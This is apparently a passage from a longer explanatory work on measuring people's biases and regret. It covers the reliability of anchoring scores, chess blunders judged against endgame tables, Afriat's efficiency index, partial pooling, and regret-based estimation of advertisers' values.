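*Reliability* is the share of the variation in test scores that comes from stable differences between people. Here it is the variance of personal biases divided by the sum of the two variances. The two invented groups below have the same average bias and the same reliability.

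| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of personal biases | 0.05 | 1 |
| Variance of noise | 0.95 | 19 |
| Reliability of one answer | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average regret | 2 | 21 |

In the first group, people's biases have a standard deviation of only 0.22, so the average of 1 is close to right for nearly everyone. In the second, the standard deviation is 1, so the average is a poor guide to any one person's bias. If the biases follow a bell curve, about one person in six in this group is biased in the opposite direction. To tell these groups apart, a researcher needs to know how much people's biases vary, as well as what share of the variation in their answers is stable.

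### Scoring individuals

Psychologists have tried to give each person a score for susceptibility to anchoring. One common score is

(estimate − anchor) ÷ (true value − anchor).

The measure is 0 for someone who repeats the anchor and 1 for someone who gives the right answer. Other versions cut off anything below 0 or above 1, or use the difference between the estimate and the anchor, with or without its sign.

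If these scores measured a stable trait, someone who stayed close to the anchor on one question would tend to do so on others. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, using four versions of the score in 41 studies with 9,825 participants. The average correlation between two questions was 0.126.

A longer test can make up for weak questions, because noise tends to cancel out while a stable tendency adds up. If r is the average correlation between two questions, then

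reliability of n questions = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

| Number of questions | Reliability if r is 0.05 | Reliability if r is 0.126 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 28 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 76 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The median study in the collection had six questions, so its scores would have a reliability of about 0.46 if its questions were typical. A common target for tests of individuals is 0.8. Even at that level, the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so someone who seems average could be well into the top or bottom quarter.

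The figure of 0.126 is probably too high, so twenty-eight questions would probably not be enough. Röseler and colleagues found that where the correlations were high, the scores mostly reflected whether people gave high or low numbers in general. If every anchor in a study is too high, someone who tends to give high numbers will stay close to all of them and seem very susceptible to anchoring. The highest correlation, 0.93, came from a study in which people priced three hotels at once after seeing the same anchor. Their answers agreed with one another, but that is weak evidence of how the same people would respond to an anchor on the length of a river.

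Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, designed an experiment to avoid this problem. They asked about quantities as different as the weight of a polar bear, the number of sugar cubes in a bottle of cola and the height of the Zugspitze, Germany's highest mountain. The low anchor was the true value divided by 1.8, and the high anchor was the true value times 1.8. Each of the 78 participants saw one anchor per question, high for half of the questions and low for the other half.

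Weber and Röseler explained anchoring to the participants and asked them to resist it. The anchors still had a significant effect on 14 of the 17 questions analyzed, and on some questions the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by more than a standard deviation. But the four ways of scoring individuals were almost useless. The best had a reliability of 0.15, and the estimates for the other three were negative, which Weber and Röseler treated as zero.

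The 17-question test has a reliability of 0.15, and it would need about 385 similar questions to reach 0.8. Someone who scored 10 points above the average on the 17-question test would probably be only about 1.5 points above it in stable susceptibility. After the quiz, participants could look up how their susceptibility compared with everyone else's, but the differences they saw were mostly noise.

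### Why strong effects can rank people badly

Anchors dependably moved the group, but researchers could learn little from this about its individual members. Röseler and colleagues connect this to what Hedge, Powell and Sumner called the reliability paradox in 2018, in which tasks with large, robust average effects often have very low reliability.

In the first of the two invented groups, the average bias is as large as the standard deviation of a single answer, so an experiment with 20 people would almost always detect it. But the personal biases are so similar that ranking the same 20 people by one answer each would be barely better than ranking them at random. If some people had a strong bias and others had none, the ranking would improve, but the average bias would be harder to detect.

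Experimenters have good reason to prefer tasks that affect nearly everyone in the same way, because these give clear results with small samples. But such tasks are bad at telling people apart. An exam question that every pupil gets wrong reliably shows that the class does not understand something, but it does not help the teacher decide who gets the top mark. A researcher who borrows a famous experiment to test individuals may therefore have picked a task that became famous partly because it affects nearly everyone in the same way.

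### Poor scores or no stable differences?

Attempts to score individuals may have failed because the scores don't capture stable differences in people's susceptibility to bias, or because there are hardly any stable differences to capture.

The scores have faults. A participant might be convinced that the Zugspitze is 4,000 metres high, when it is 2,962, and pay no attention to anchors. With the high anchor of 5,332 metres, the formula gives him 0.56, which looks like strong anchoring. With the low anchor of 1,646 metres, it gives him 1.79. His score depends on which anchor he saw, although neither influenced him.

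The question about the shortest distance between Russia and the United States is even worse. The answer is 4 kilometres, the distance between two islands in the Bering Strait, and the anchors were 2 and 7. Many people guessed thousands. Someone who says 2,000 kilometres scores 999 with the low anchor and about −664 with the high one. Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 makes them less extreme, but the same answer then counts as complete independence from the low anchor and complete reliance on the high one. A few questions like this could hide a real difference between people.

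Weber and Röseler concluded that knowledge did not cause their result, because they found only small or moderate differences between people who said they had guessed and people who said they had some idea of the answer. But this check does not remove the problem, because the man with the wrong mountain in mind and someone who was nearly right would both say they had some idea.

Röseler and colleagues suggest several versions of the other explanation: anchoring may affect everyone equally, susceptibility may change rapidly, or no such trait may exist. If everyone is equally susceptible, the average bias also describes Nina. If her susceptibility changes from hour to hour, it has no single value, though she could still have an average over many decisions.

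Some of the evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. Meta-analyses have found that anchoring is, on average, unrelated to intelligence or the main personality traits. We would expect this if there were no stable differences between people, but also if the anchoring scores were unreliable. If those scores have a reliability of 0.15, a true correlation of 0.3 with intelligence would appear as about 0.12, even with a perfect measure of intelligence.

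Research on related effects suggests that people differ in how they respond to outside numbers. In studies of advice taking, a person makes an estimate, hears somebody else's and then revises their own. Someone who first says 100 metres, hears 200 and settles on 130 has moved 30% of the way. In hindsight bias, people who have learned the right answer remember their earlier estimate as closer to it than it was. *Assimilation to External Cues* (Rebholz, Röseler and Groß, 2025) compared both effects with anchoring, using data from three published experiments with 344 participants. It found high reliability for advice taking, moderate reliability for hindsight bias and none for anchoring, though the conference report gives no coefficients.

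One possible reason is that a person's first estimate provides a baseline. The man who thinks the Zugspitze is 4,000 metres high would say so before hearing any advice, so his error would no longer be mistaken for susceptibility. But Röseler and colleagues argue that advice-taking scores measure something different from anchoring. A first estimate can also act as an anchor, so someone who sticks to it may be just as anchored as someone who adopts the advice.

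Following advice is also often sensible. Someone who moves 80% of the way towards a surveyor's estimate may be using the information better than someone who moves 10%. The score can therefore be highly reliable without measuring a bias, and calculating regret from it would require knowing how good the advice was. Rebholz and colleagues add that other differences between their three experiments could not fully account for the gap in reliability, and they plan to test all three effects in a common design.

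A better model might also help, such as the one Turner and Schley proposed in 2016, which has one version for comparing groups and another for individual differences. A researcher can use such a model to estimate each person's susceptibility, but would still have to find that the estimate stayed roughly the same on new questions to show that it describes the person.

On balance, the evidence that the existing scores do not work is much clearer than the evidence that people are all alike. The mountain and the Bering Strait would spoil the scores even if people differed a great deal.

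A fairer test would ask one person many unrelated questions, randomly assign each a high or low anchor, and compare the person's average answers under high and low anchors. Röseler and colleagues recommend varying the questions and giving everyone both kinds of anchor. No question would need to be repeated, and mistaken beliefs about mountains would tend to cancel out. The first anchor might also affect later answers less than it did with the unpleasant sounds, since an anchor for a question about polar bears should have less influence on a question about sugar.

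This method requires many questions. Suppose the answers to each question are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and half of the anchors are high. The standard error of one person's measured effect is then about 2 ÷ √n for n questions. With 17 questions it is about 0.49, so the 95% margin of error is larger than the average effect of 0.825, and the test could not reliably distinguish a person of average susceptibility from someone immune to anchors. The margin falls to about 0.4 with 100 questions and about 0.2 with 400. Measuring one person's susceptibility therefore seems possible in principle, if that person is willing to answer several hundred questions and remains equally susceptible throughout.

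## Measures that score one person at a time

A good test of one person's susceptibility to anchors would need about 400 decisions, which is roughly how many a player makes in ten games of online chess. Most players are also trying to win, so an observer can look for their errors without first inferring what they want.

### Errors in solved endgames

Judging a chess move usually means relying on a chess program, and even a strong program may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result. Positions with six or fewer pieces are an exception, because computers have solved them all by working backwards from the end of the game. The resulting tables show whether each position is a win, loss or draw if both sides play perfectly.

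In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used these tables to judge 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet server and 880,000 by players in top international tournaments. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They left out positions that were already lost, since no move could make those worse. If a win is worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, a blunder is a move with step regret above zero.

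The positions differed greatly in how many ways they offered to go wrong. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple formula roughly describes how often people blunder in a position with n legal moves, b of which are blunders:

chance of a blunder = b ÷ (c × (n − b) + b).

Here c is how many times likelier a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. It was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. For a position with ten legal moves, the formula gives these figures:

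| Blunders among the ten moves | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 6% | 1% |
| 9 | 38% | 8% |

How dangerous a chess position is can matter more than a large difference in skill. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90% of their possible moves were blunders than amateurs rated 1200 did when only 30% were.

Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict which amateur decisions were blunders. Exactly half of the decisions were, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions based on how many blunders were available to the player, and to the opponent on the next move, were 75% accurate. Accuracy was 55% using only the players' ratings and 53% using only the time left. Skill mattered more when the position was held constant. In 25 positions that came up very often, accuracy was 62% using only ratings and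 54% using only the time left.

So a player's raw blunder rate depends heavily on the positions they get into. Someone who enjoys wild positions will look worse than an equally able player who prefers quiet ones, just as Sofia looks better if nobody sees her in front of the doughnut shop. Comparing each player with other people in the same positions would be fairer, but the result would still depend on which positions were chosen, because in a few common ones stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

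When positions are comparable, the remaining problem is mostly sample size. For a player who blunders 10% of the time, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points after 100 decisions and 0.6 after 10,000. Regular online players make that many decisions, though only some occur in solved endgames.

### Mistakes as a signature

A blunder rate doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a player makes, so researchers have built models that predict a particular person's moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a neural network that predicts what typical players at a given level will do. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of Maia on the games of each of 400 people who had played at least 20,000 games. The personal models correctly predicted 4 to 5 percentage points more of their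 players' moves than the best general model did. The gain was smaller for people who had played fewer games, and for those who had played the fewest, the personal models did worse than the general model.

| Games the person had played | General model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Differences of a few percentage points add up over many moves, enough to identify a player. Given 100 games by one of the 400 players, McIlroy-Young and colleagues could tell who it was 98% of the time by checking whose model predicted the moves best. When they used only moves that had cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, they were right 98.9% of the time. Individual chess players evidently make distinctive mistakes, whereas attempts to score individuals for anchoring have mostly measured noise.

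Part of the signature comes from habits in the opening, where players meet the same positions repeatedly. Without the first thirty moves of each game, counting both sides' moves, accuracy in identifying a player from 100 games dropped to 55%, still far above the 0.25% expected by chance.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tried to identify players using only a chess program's estimates of how much each move lost, which are close to a record of step regrets. This method was right at most 1.4% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the method was simple and seems to have judged one game at a time. But the result is what one would expect if many players lose similar amounts for different reasons. One player may overlook knights while another rushes the endgame, and a coach would need to know which mistake a player makes.

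Personal style can also carry over to new opponents. Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, modelled eight elite players using only their games against outsiders, and then had the models play one another. There are 40,320 ways to assign the eight names to the models, and with one of two methods, the correct assignment gave the closest match between the models' openings and those of the real games. The same method did little to predict who won. Openings are probably a favourable test of whether style carries over, since professionals prepare them in advance.

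### Players who want something besides winning

Endgame tables value each move by assuming that both sides then play perfectly, which is a strange standard for a game between two people who make mistakes. Suppose two moves both keep a draw, but the opponent will lose 30% of the time after the first and 10% of the time after the second, and otherwise draw. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, the first move is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × ½ = 0.65 and the second is worth 0.55. A player who chooses the second has a step regret of 0.1, but the tables treat the moves as equally good. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which chess researchers call speculative play, and leave it for later work.

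The clock causes a related problem. McIlroy-Young and colleagues excluded the fastest games because players sometimes make mistakes on purpose in them to avoid running out of time. Such a move may be the best way to win the game, even though it is poor if judged by the position alone.

Players may also want something other than to win, such as to try out an unfamiliar opening or to let a daughter win. These exceptions hardly matter over millions of games, but when measuring one person they could make up a whole evening's play. The endgame tables measure how much a player loses if they want to win, but can't be used to check whether they do.

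### Two shopping trips that contradict each other

Economists have a way to score individuals without specifying a goal. It looks for choices that no single goal could explain.

Suppose someone has $10 to spend on fruit on each of two days.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | What they buy | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $8 |
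| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $8 |

On Monday they could have had Tuesday's basket and $2 worth of extra fruit, but chose Monday's basket. On Tuesday they did the reverse. If their tastes are the same on both days and more fruit is always better, at least one of these choices was a mistake.

The economist Sydney Afriat proposed measuring how serious such contradictions are. Normally, a chosen basket counts as at least as good as any basket the person could have bought for the same money. Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* relaxes this with a number e between 0 and 1. A chosen basket A then counts as at least as good as basket B only if

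e × (cost of A) ≥ cost of B, at the prices when the person chose A.

If the left side is strictly larger, A counts as better. The index is the largest e at which the comparisons don't contradict one another. When e is 0.8, the shopper's $10 counts as $8, which is what the other basket would have cost. Each basket is then at least as good as the other, so the shopper may like them equally. Any higher e would make each basket better than the other, which is impossible, so the index is 0.8.

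Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, explain that such a number can be read as meaning that the shopper spends more than they need to in order to get what they want. This would be true, for example, if they valued a basket at either the number of apples plus twice the pears or twice the apples plus the pears, whichever is smaller. Both baskets would then be worth 8, and on each day the shopper could have bought the other basket and kept $2. By spending the full $10 well, for example on 4 apples and 3 pears on Monday, they could have had a basket worth 10, so their regret is 2 per day.

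The shopper looks worse under other goals. If they only want as many pieces of fruit as possible, they got six each day when they could have had ten. But under any fixed goal for which more fruit is always better, the waste is at least 20% on at least one of the two days.

### Consistency and wealth

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, calculated this index for 1,182 adults from a panel meant to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person completed 25 rounds online. In each round they divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that both were equally likely to be chosen. The exchange rate between the accounts varied from round to round. In one round, for instance, a person might be able to choose 50 points in the first account, 100 in the second, or any mixture on the line between. At the end the computer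 picked one round and paid 25 cents a point.

People with higher incomes and more education were more consistent on average, as were younger people. Among those mainly responsible for their household's finances, a consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and family circumstances. Choi and colleagues conclude that the experiment measures an ability that matters in many kinds of decision.

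Evidence from other choices makes this conclusion harder to accept. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) found no correlation between people's scores for risky choices in an experiment and their scores for food purchases at a supermarket, on Afriat's index or three alternatives. Repeated testing also suggests that such scores have moderate to poor reliability, apparently because people differ too little in consistency. The link with wealth may still be real, but the score could be measuring something narrower than good judgement, such as patience with a repetitive task on a screen.

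### A consistent bias gets a perfect score

Suppose one of the Dutch participants puts everything into the first account in every round. In the round described above, he gets an even chance of 50 points when he could have had an even chance of 100. It is hard to see why anyone who wanted money would do this. But his choices never contradict one another, because someone who wanted only points in the first account would make the same choices. His index is therefore 1, the highest possible score.

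The index measures loss against the goal that best fits a person's choices, so it cannot detect a bias that the person applies consistently. If Nina divided money between today and next week at various exchange rates, and always counted next week's money at half its value, she too would score 1, as would someone who really cared half as much about next week. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that the test makes no assumptions about what is reasonable to maximise, and that a person who handles a hard problem by following a simple rule may look consistent without revealing their true preferences.

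This resembles the greedy pair, which eliminates Nina's regret by assuming she wants to do whatever she does. Afriat's index is less permissive because a single goal has to explain all of a person's choices. It therefore gives a lower bound on how much a person wastes, provided their wants stay fixed and they always prefer more. They may waste much more if their true goal is different.

*On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) questions even the common reading of the index as wasted income. It shows that a person with less stable preferences than someone else can appear more rational. One reason for care is that the index depends on the budgets a person faces. Suppose the fruit shopper's tastes change between Monday and Tuesday as before, but on Tuesday they have $30 and buy 12 apples and 6 pears. That basket would have cost $24 on Monday, more than they had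 to spend, so the contradiction disappears and the index rises to 1, even though their tastes changed just as much.

### Borrowing from other people

With only a few observations of someone, a researcher can improve an estimate by using what other people are like. *Partial pooling* does this by taking a weighted average:

pooled estimate = w × (the person's own average) + (1 − w) × (the group's average).

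The weight w depends on how much people differ and how noisy the measurements are. With n measurements of the person,

w = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance of noise ÷ n).

For a single measurement, w is the reliability of that measurement. Suppose regret over lunch averages 2 in some group. People's true averages have a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in one measurement has a standard deviation of 2. Nina's measurements average 6.

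| Measurements of Nina | Weight on her own average | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 5.6 |

The more we know about Nina, the less the others' measurements affect her estimate. With four measurements per person, pooling halves the average squared error across the whole group, from 1 to 0.5.

Pooling works less well for unusual people. With four measurements, it improves the estimate for anyone whose true average is within about 1.7 of the group's, which is about 92% of people if they follow a bell curve, and makes it worse for everyone else. If Nina's true regret is 6, her expected squared error is 4.25 with pooling and 1 without it. Pooling moves extreme results toward the group average because they are usually partly luck. This makes the few people who really are extreme look more ordinary than they are, and they may be the people a researcher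 most wants to find.

One remedy is to pull each person's estimate towards those of similar people instead of towards everybody's. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) did something like this for chess in *Learning to Imitate with Less*. They found the players with long records whose moves most resembled a newcomer's, and started the newcomer's model from a blend of those players. With 20 games from the newcomer, the personal model predicted 53.2% of moves, compared with about 51.5% for the general model it came from. Starting from players with the same rating, whatever their style, gave 52.5%. The earlier method had done worse than a general model even with 1,000 games.

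Tang and colleagues also varied how much of the model could adapt to the new player. With 20 games, it was slightly better to adjust only a short description of the individual and leave everything the players had in common fixed, but with 500 games it was slightly better to adjust everything. The formula for w would lead us to expect this, though they did not use it.

The idea also works across very different tasks. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, fitted one model to about 7 million choices from 137 psychology experiments. It predicts a person's next choice partly from their earlier behaviour in the session. On new sessions, it beat Centaur, a large language model trained on human behaviour, in 47 of 62 studies. In simulations of the experiments, it reproduced 50 of 67 published effects. But it predicts what people do without separating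 their goals from their errors, so it cannot measure their regret on its own.

### Stable numbers and stable wants

An estimate that changes every week is of little use for describing a person. But people themselves vary, and Tang and colleagues point out that the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position. Hanna reports that Park and colleagues built language-model versions of 1,052 real people from interviews and surveys, then compared how well these predicted the people's survey answers with how well the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The language-model versions did 86% as well as the people themselves.

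Some fitted numbers are very stable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Keystroke Biomarkers in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) describes 31 people who typed in two clinic sessions, weeks to months apart. The researchers inferred the weight each person's reward function gave to speed, separately for each session. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.951, and about 90% of the variation came from lasting differences between people. Even so, a single session could detect a change in one person only if the change was as large as the typical difference between patients 17 points apart on a clinical scale of movement symptoms.

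This weight probably does not measure what people want. Parkinson's disease slows movement, so a patient may type slowly while wishing to type fast. A method that assumes people type about as well as they can for their own goals will infer, at every visit, that the patient cares little about speed. The number may be an excellent measure of the illness. High reliability shows that something about the person is stable, but it could be the planner as easily as the reward function.

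When people's answers change, it is hard to tell noise from a change of mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tracked whether people answered repeated moral scenarios the same way over several sessions, and whether the models fitted to their answers in different sessions agreed. People were less consistent on scenarios where the model fitted to their answers was less certain. Noise would produce this pattern, but so would people who had not yet made up their minds.

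### Why estimated regret comes out too high

To calculate regret, a researcher also has to find the best available option, and the option that looks best is often one the researcher has overestimated. Other scores do not have this problem.

Suppose a diner likes three dishes equally, so her regret is 0 whichever one she orders. A researcher estimates how much she would enjoy each dish, with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for the dish she ordered is right on average, but the highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average, so the researcher estimates her regret at 0.85 on average. With 30 dishes the excess is about 2, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes. A longer menu would make her seem less rational even though her regret would still be 0.

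More data of the same kind would not help. If the researcher made new estimates of the dishes at each of a thousand lunches and averaged the results, the average would still be about 0.85, though it would be more precise. Solved endgames avoid the problem because their tables contain no estimation errors.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, recommend treating the estimates sceptically and combining them with prior expectations before choosing the best option. The arithmetic is the same as in partial pooling, but applied to options instead of people. Suppose the true values of the dishes on a menu have a standard deviation of 1, and the researcher's errors are as large as before. Each estimate should then get a weight of ½, which means the researcher should halve its distance from the average dish.

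If the diner orders at random from three such dishes, her true regret averages 0.85. The uncorrected estimate averages 1.20, and the corrected one averages 0.60. The corrected estimate is lower than her true regret because the researcher cannot always tell which dish is best, but it correctly measures how much she would gain, on average, by taking the researcher's advice.

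## Inferring wants by limiting how much regret is allowed

Calculating someone's regret requires knowing what they want. Some economists and computer scientists instead assume that a person's regret is small and work out which wants are compatible with that. This method needs no model of how the person chooses. The person may follow hunches, copy a rival or use a spreadsheet, as long as their regret stays small.

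The approach comes from research on online advertising. When someone searches for running shoes, the search engine holds an auction for the advertising positions on the page. Each advertiser bids an amount per click. Roughly speaking, higher bids win better positions, which get more clicks, and each advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The search engine has a record of the bids, but not of how much a click is worth to each advertiser.

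Economists had usually inferred these values by assuming an equilibrium, in which every advertiser makes the best reply to the others. In 2015, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, proposed the weaker assumption that over a long series of auctions, advertisers do little worse than if they had made the best single bid every time. The shortfall is the hindsight regret of online learning. An advertiser can have no such regret and still lose money by failing to bid more on good days, like the commuter who takes the train in all weathers.

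### What bids reveal about the value of a click

Suppose an advertiser makes the same bid all week. A higher bid would have brought 4 more clicks for $8 more, and a lower bid would have lost 5 clicks and saved $5. If the advertiser has no regret, a click is worth at most $2 to them, since otherwise the higher bid would have been better, and at least $1, since otherwise the lower bid would have been better.

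Now allow a regret of $2 for the week. The higher bid may then be up to $2 better than the actual one, so 4 clicks may be worth up to $10, or $2.50 each. The lower bid may also be up to $2 better, so 5 clicks need only be worth $3, or $0.60 each. In general, every alternative bid has to satisfy

value per click × extra clicks ≤ extra cost + allowed regret,

where the extra clicks and the extra cost are negative for a lower bid.

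| Regret allowed | Lowest value of a click | Highest value of a click |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| $2 | $0.60 | $2.50 |
| $5 | $0 | $3.25 |

Each extra dollar of regret we allow widens the range by 45 cents, so we learn less when we permit more irrationality. Nekipelov and his co-authors describe all the compatible pairs of value and regret. On a graph with value along the bottom and allowed regret up the side, each alternative bid rules out everything on one side of a straight line. The remaining set gets wider towards the top. It is also closed and convex, meaning it includes its edges and has no dents or holes.

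For some advertisers, the smallest regret in the set is above zero. Suppose an advertiser kept changing its bid, and a steady high bid would have brought 4 more clicks for only $2 more, while a steady low bid would have brought 5 fewer clicks and saved $5. For the advertiser to have no regret, a click would have to be worth at most $0.50 and at least $1, which is impossible. The smallest regret that any value allows is about $1.11, when a click is worth about $0.78. The advertiser therefore lost at least $1.11, whatever a click was worth. Afriat's index gives a similar lower bound for shoppers.

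To get a single estimate, Nekipelov and colleagues choose the value with the smallest relative regret, which is regret as a share of the profit from the best single bid. They use relative regret because regrets in dollars are hard to compare between different advertisements. But dividing by profit can favour high values. Suppose the advertiser with the changing bids got 10 clicks for $7. If a click is worth $1, the advertiser made $3 when it could have made $5, so its regret is $2, or 40%. If a click is worth $2, the advertiser made $13 when it could have made $19, so its regret rises to $6 but its relative regret falls to 32%.

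Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine advertisers who often changed their bids on the search engine Bing. The average bid was typically about 60% of the estimated value of a click. Each listing pairs an advertisement with a search term, and about 30% of the listings had a relative regret of almost zero. The relative regret of the rest was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%, which the researchers took as a sign that the advertisers were still learning how to bid on those listings. The researchers could not check their estimates because they did not know the true values.

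### How much regret to allow

The same reasoning applies to lunch. If every day is alike, the best single plan is also the best policy, so hindsight regret and Armstrong and Mindermann's regret are equal. Suppose we know all of Nina's rewards except d, the total worth of a doughnut. She gets d − 1 each day and could get 9 at the café, so her regret is 10 − d as long as d is at most 10. If we allow a regret of 1, we conclude that a doughnut is worth at least 9 to her. It is really worth 4, so we would have to allow a regret of 6 to include the right answer.

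For Sofia, who takes the long street, a limit of 1 implies only that a doughnut is worth at most 10, which is true. The method works for her because her regret is within that limit. A safe limit has to be at least as large as the person's actual regret, and if we knew their actual regret, we would already have measured their bias.

Even a generous limit on regret can rule out absurd goals, such as reversed ones, that behaviour alone cannot. If the advertiser who made the same bid all week wanted to avoid clicks, its regret would be more than $5, because the lower bid would have saved $5 and brought fewer clicks. Raising the limit far enough makes these goals possible again, as they must be if any planner is allowed. The limit is a normative assumption about how badly people choose.

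A limit is easier to justify when software sets the prices. In *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, Lomys and Magnolfi (2024) extended the approach from advertising auctions to a broad class of repeated games and applied it to Swappa, a marketplace for used smartphones. They assumed that the largest sellers set prices with algorithms whose average regret shrinks to zero. Computer scientists have proved how quickly this happens for many such algorithms, so a researcher can calculate how much regret to allow after a given number of rounds. There is no comparable theorem for people like Nina. The sellers' estimated markups averaged $21 to $51 per phone.

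### An experiment with known values

Nisan and Noti (2017), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on people whose values they knew. They used data from an experiment they had run earlier with 120 players in groups of five. Each group played 1,500 auctions, one per second, and players could change their bids at any time. A click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, and each player in a group randomly received a different one of these values. Players who finished with more coins earned more money.

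Half of the groups used a payment rule called VCG, under which it is always best to bid one's true value. The other half used GSP, the rule common among search engines, under which the best bid depends on the other bids. Under each rule, half of the groups were told what a click was worth to them, and the rest had to work it out from their earnings.

The players never settled into an equilibrium. They changed their bids more often as the game went on, even when they knew their values and should have bid them. But their regret fell with experience, so assuming low regret was at least more realistic than assuming equilibrium.

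The regret method's estimates were no less accurate, even though it relies on the weaker assumption. In the VCG auctions, its typical error was 23.4% of the true value, the same as for the equilibrium method, which takes a player's average bid as their value. In the GSP auctions, the regret method's error was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two equilibrium methods. Only the difference between 25.5% and 30.6% was statistically significant.

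Players' regret depended heavily on the value they received. In the second half of the game, those with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best single bid would have earned them, while those with the lowest lost more than 50%. The difference was smaller in coins, because low-value players had little to gain. Nisan and Noti assigned the values at random, so the gap could not be due to the players' education or character.

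The low-value players lost so much because they bid too high. A player with a value of 21 coins usually does best to accept a poor position at a low price, but Nisan and Noti suggest that players found this frustrating and kept trying to win. A method that assumes low regret treats these bids as evidence that clicks are valuable. In the GSP auctions, it overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average, putting it at about 29 coins instead of 21.

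This gives another possible explanation for the Bing listings with high regret. The advertisers may still have been learning, or they may have been overbidding for clicks that were worth less to them than to their competitors. If they were overbidding, the method would have overestimated their values.

Nisan and Noti tried to correct for overbidding by dividing the estimate by 1.37 for anyone who was usually in last position. This improved accuracy, but they had calculated the correction from the true values, so the improvement shows only how much accuracy someone could gain if they already knew the size of the bias.

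The true value of a click may also not be 21 coins, because the experimenters could control how much money a click brought but not how much a player enjoyed coming first. If winning was worth a few coins to someone, 29 might be a reasonable estimate of the click's value to them, and their regret would be smaller than it appeared.

### Using more than the smallest regret

The value with the smallest regret is not necessarily the most likely one. In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017), Nisan and Noti proposed taking an average of all possible values, with less weight on values that imply more regret:

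estimate = sum of v × exp(−λ × regret(v)) ÷ sum of exp(−λ × regret(v)).

Here v runs over the possible values, regret(v) is the average regret per round the person would have if v were the true value, and λ sets how quickly the weight falls as regret rises. This resembles the Boltzmann formula but applies to a whole series of choices instead of a single one. When λ is very large, the estimate is the value with the smallest regret. When λ is zero, the person's behaviour has no effect and the estimate is the middle of the range.

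One of Nisan and Noti's examples comes from an experiment in which people repeatedly chose Up or Down while their opponents chose Left or Right. Down paid 9 against Left and 10 against Right. Up paid x against Left and nothing against Right. Over 200 rounds, the players chose Down 89% of the time, and their opponents chose Left 68% of the time. Nisan and Noti pretended not to know x and tried to infer it.

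| Possible value of x | Regret per round | Weight compared with x = 13, if λ is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 53% |
| 13 | 0.12 | 100% |
| 16 | 1.47 | 2% |

The whole-number value of x that gives the smallest regret is 13, and assuming an equilibrium gives 13.7. But regret rises much faster above 13 than below it. If x were 16, the players would have missed an obvious opportunity by choosing Up so rarely, while if x were 10, their mistake would have been small. The weighted average is 10.2, close to the true value of 10.

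The method succeeds in this example partly because of the range of values considered. Regret is fairly low all the way down to x = 0, so small values pull the average down. If Nisan and Noti had known that x was at least 8, the same formula would have given about 11.6.

Across 108 sessions of 12 such games, the typical error was 3.4 for the equilibrium method, 3.3 for the smallest regret and 2.3 for the weighted average. When Nisan and Noti made separate estimates from each player's choices, the errors rose to 4.7, 3.4 and 3.0. The weighted average was still the most accurate, although having less data made it less so. The improvement was larger in the auction experiment. The last row of the next table shows how well someone would have done by ignoring the bids and guessing 33 coins, the average value, for every player.

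| Method | Typical error in VCG auctions | Typical error in GSP auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 6.5 coins | 9.7 or 9.9 coins |
| Smallest regret | 6.3 coins | 8.0 coins |
| Weighted average | 4.2 coins | 5.1 coins |
| Guessing 33 for everyone | 8.5 coins | 8.5 coins |

In the GSP auctions, both equilibrium methods did worse than this guess, and choosing the smallest regret did only slightly better. But the weighted average clearly extracted useful information from the bids. The data are also evidence against Nekipelov and colleagues' choice of relative regret, which gave an error of 11.1 coins in the GSP auctions.

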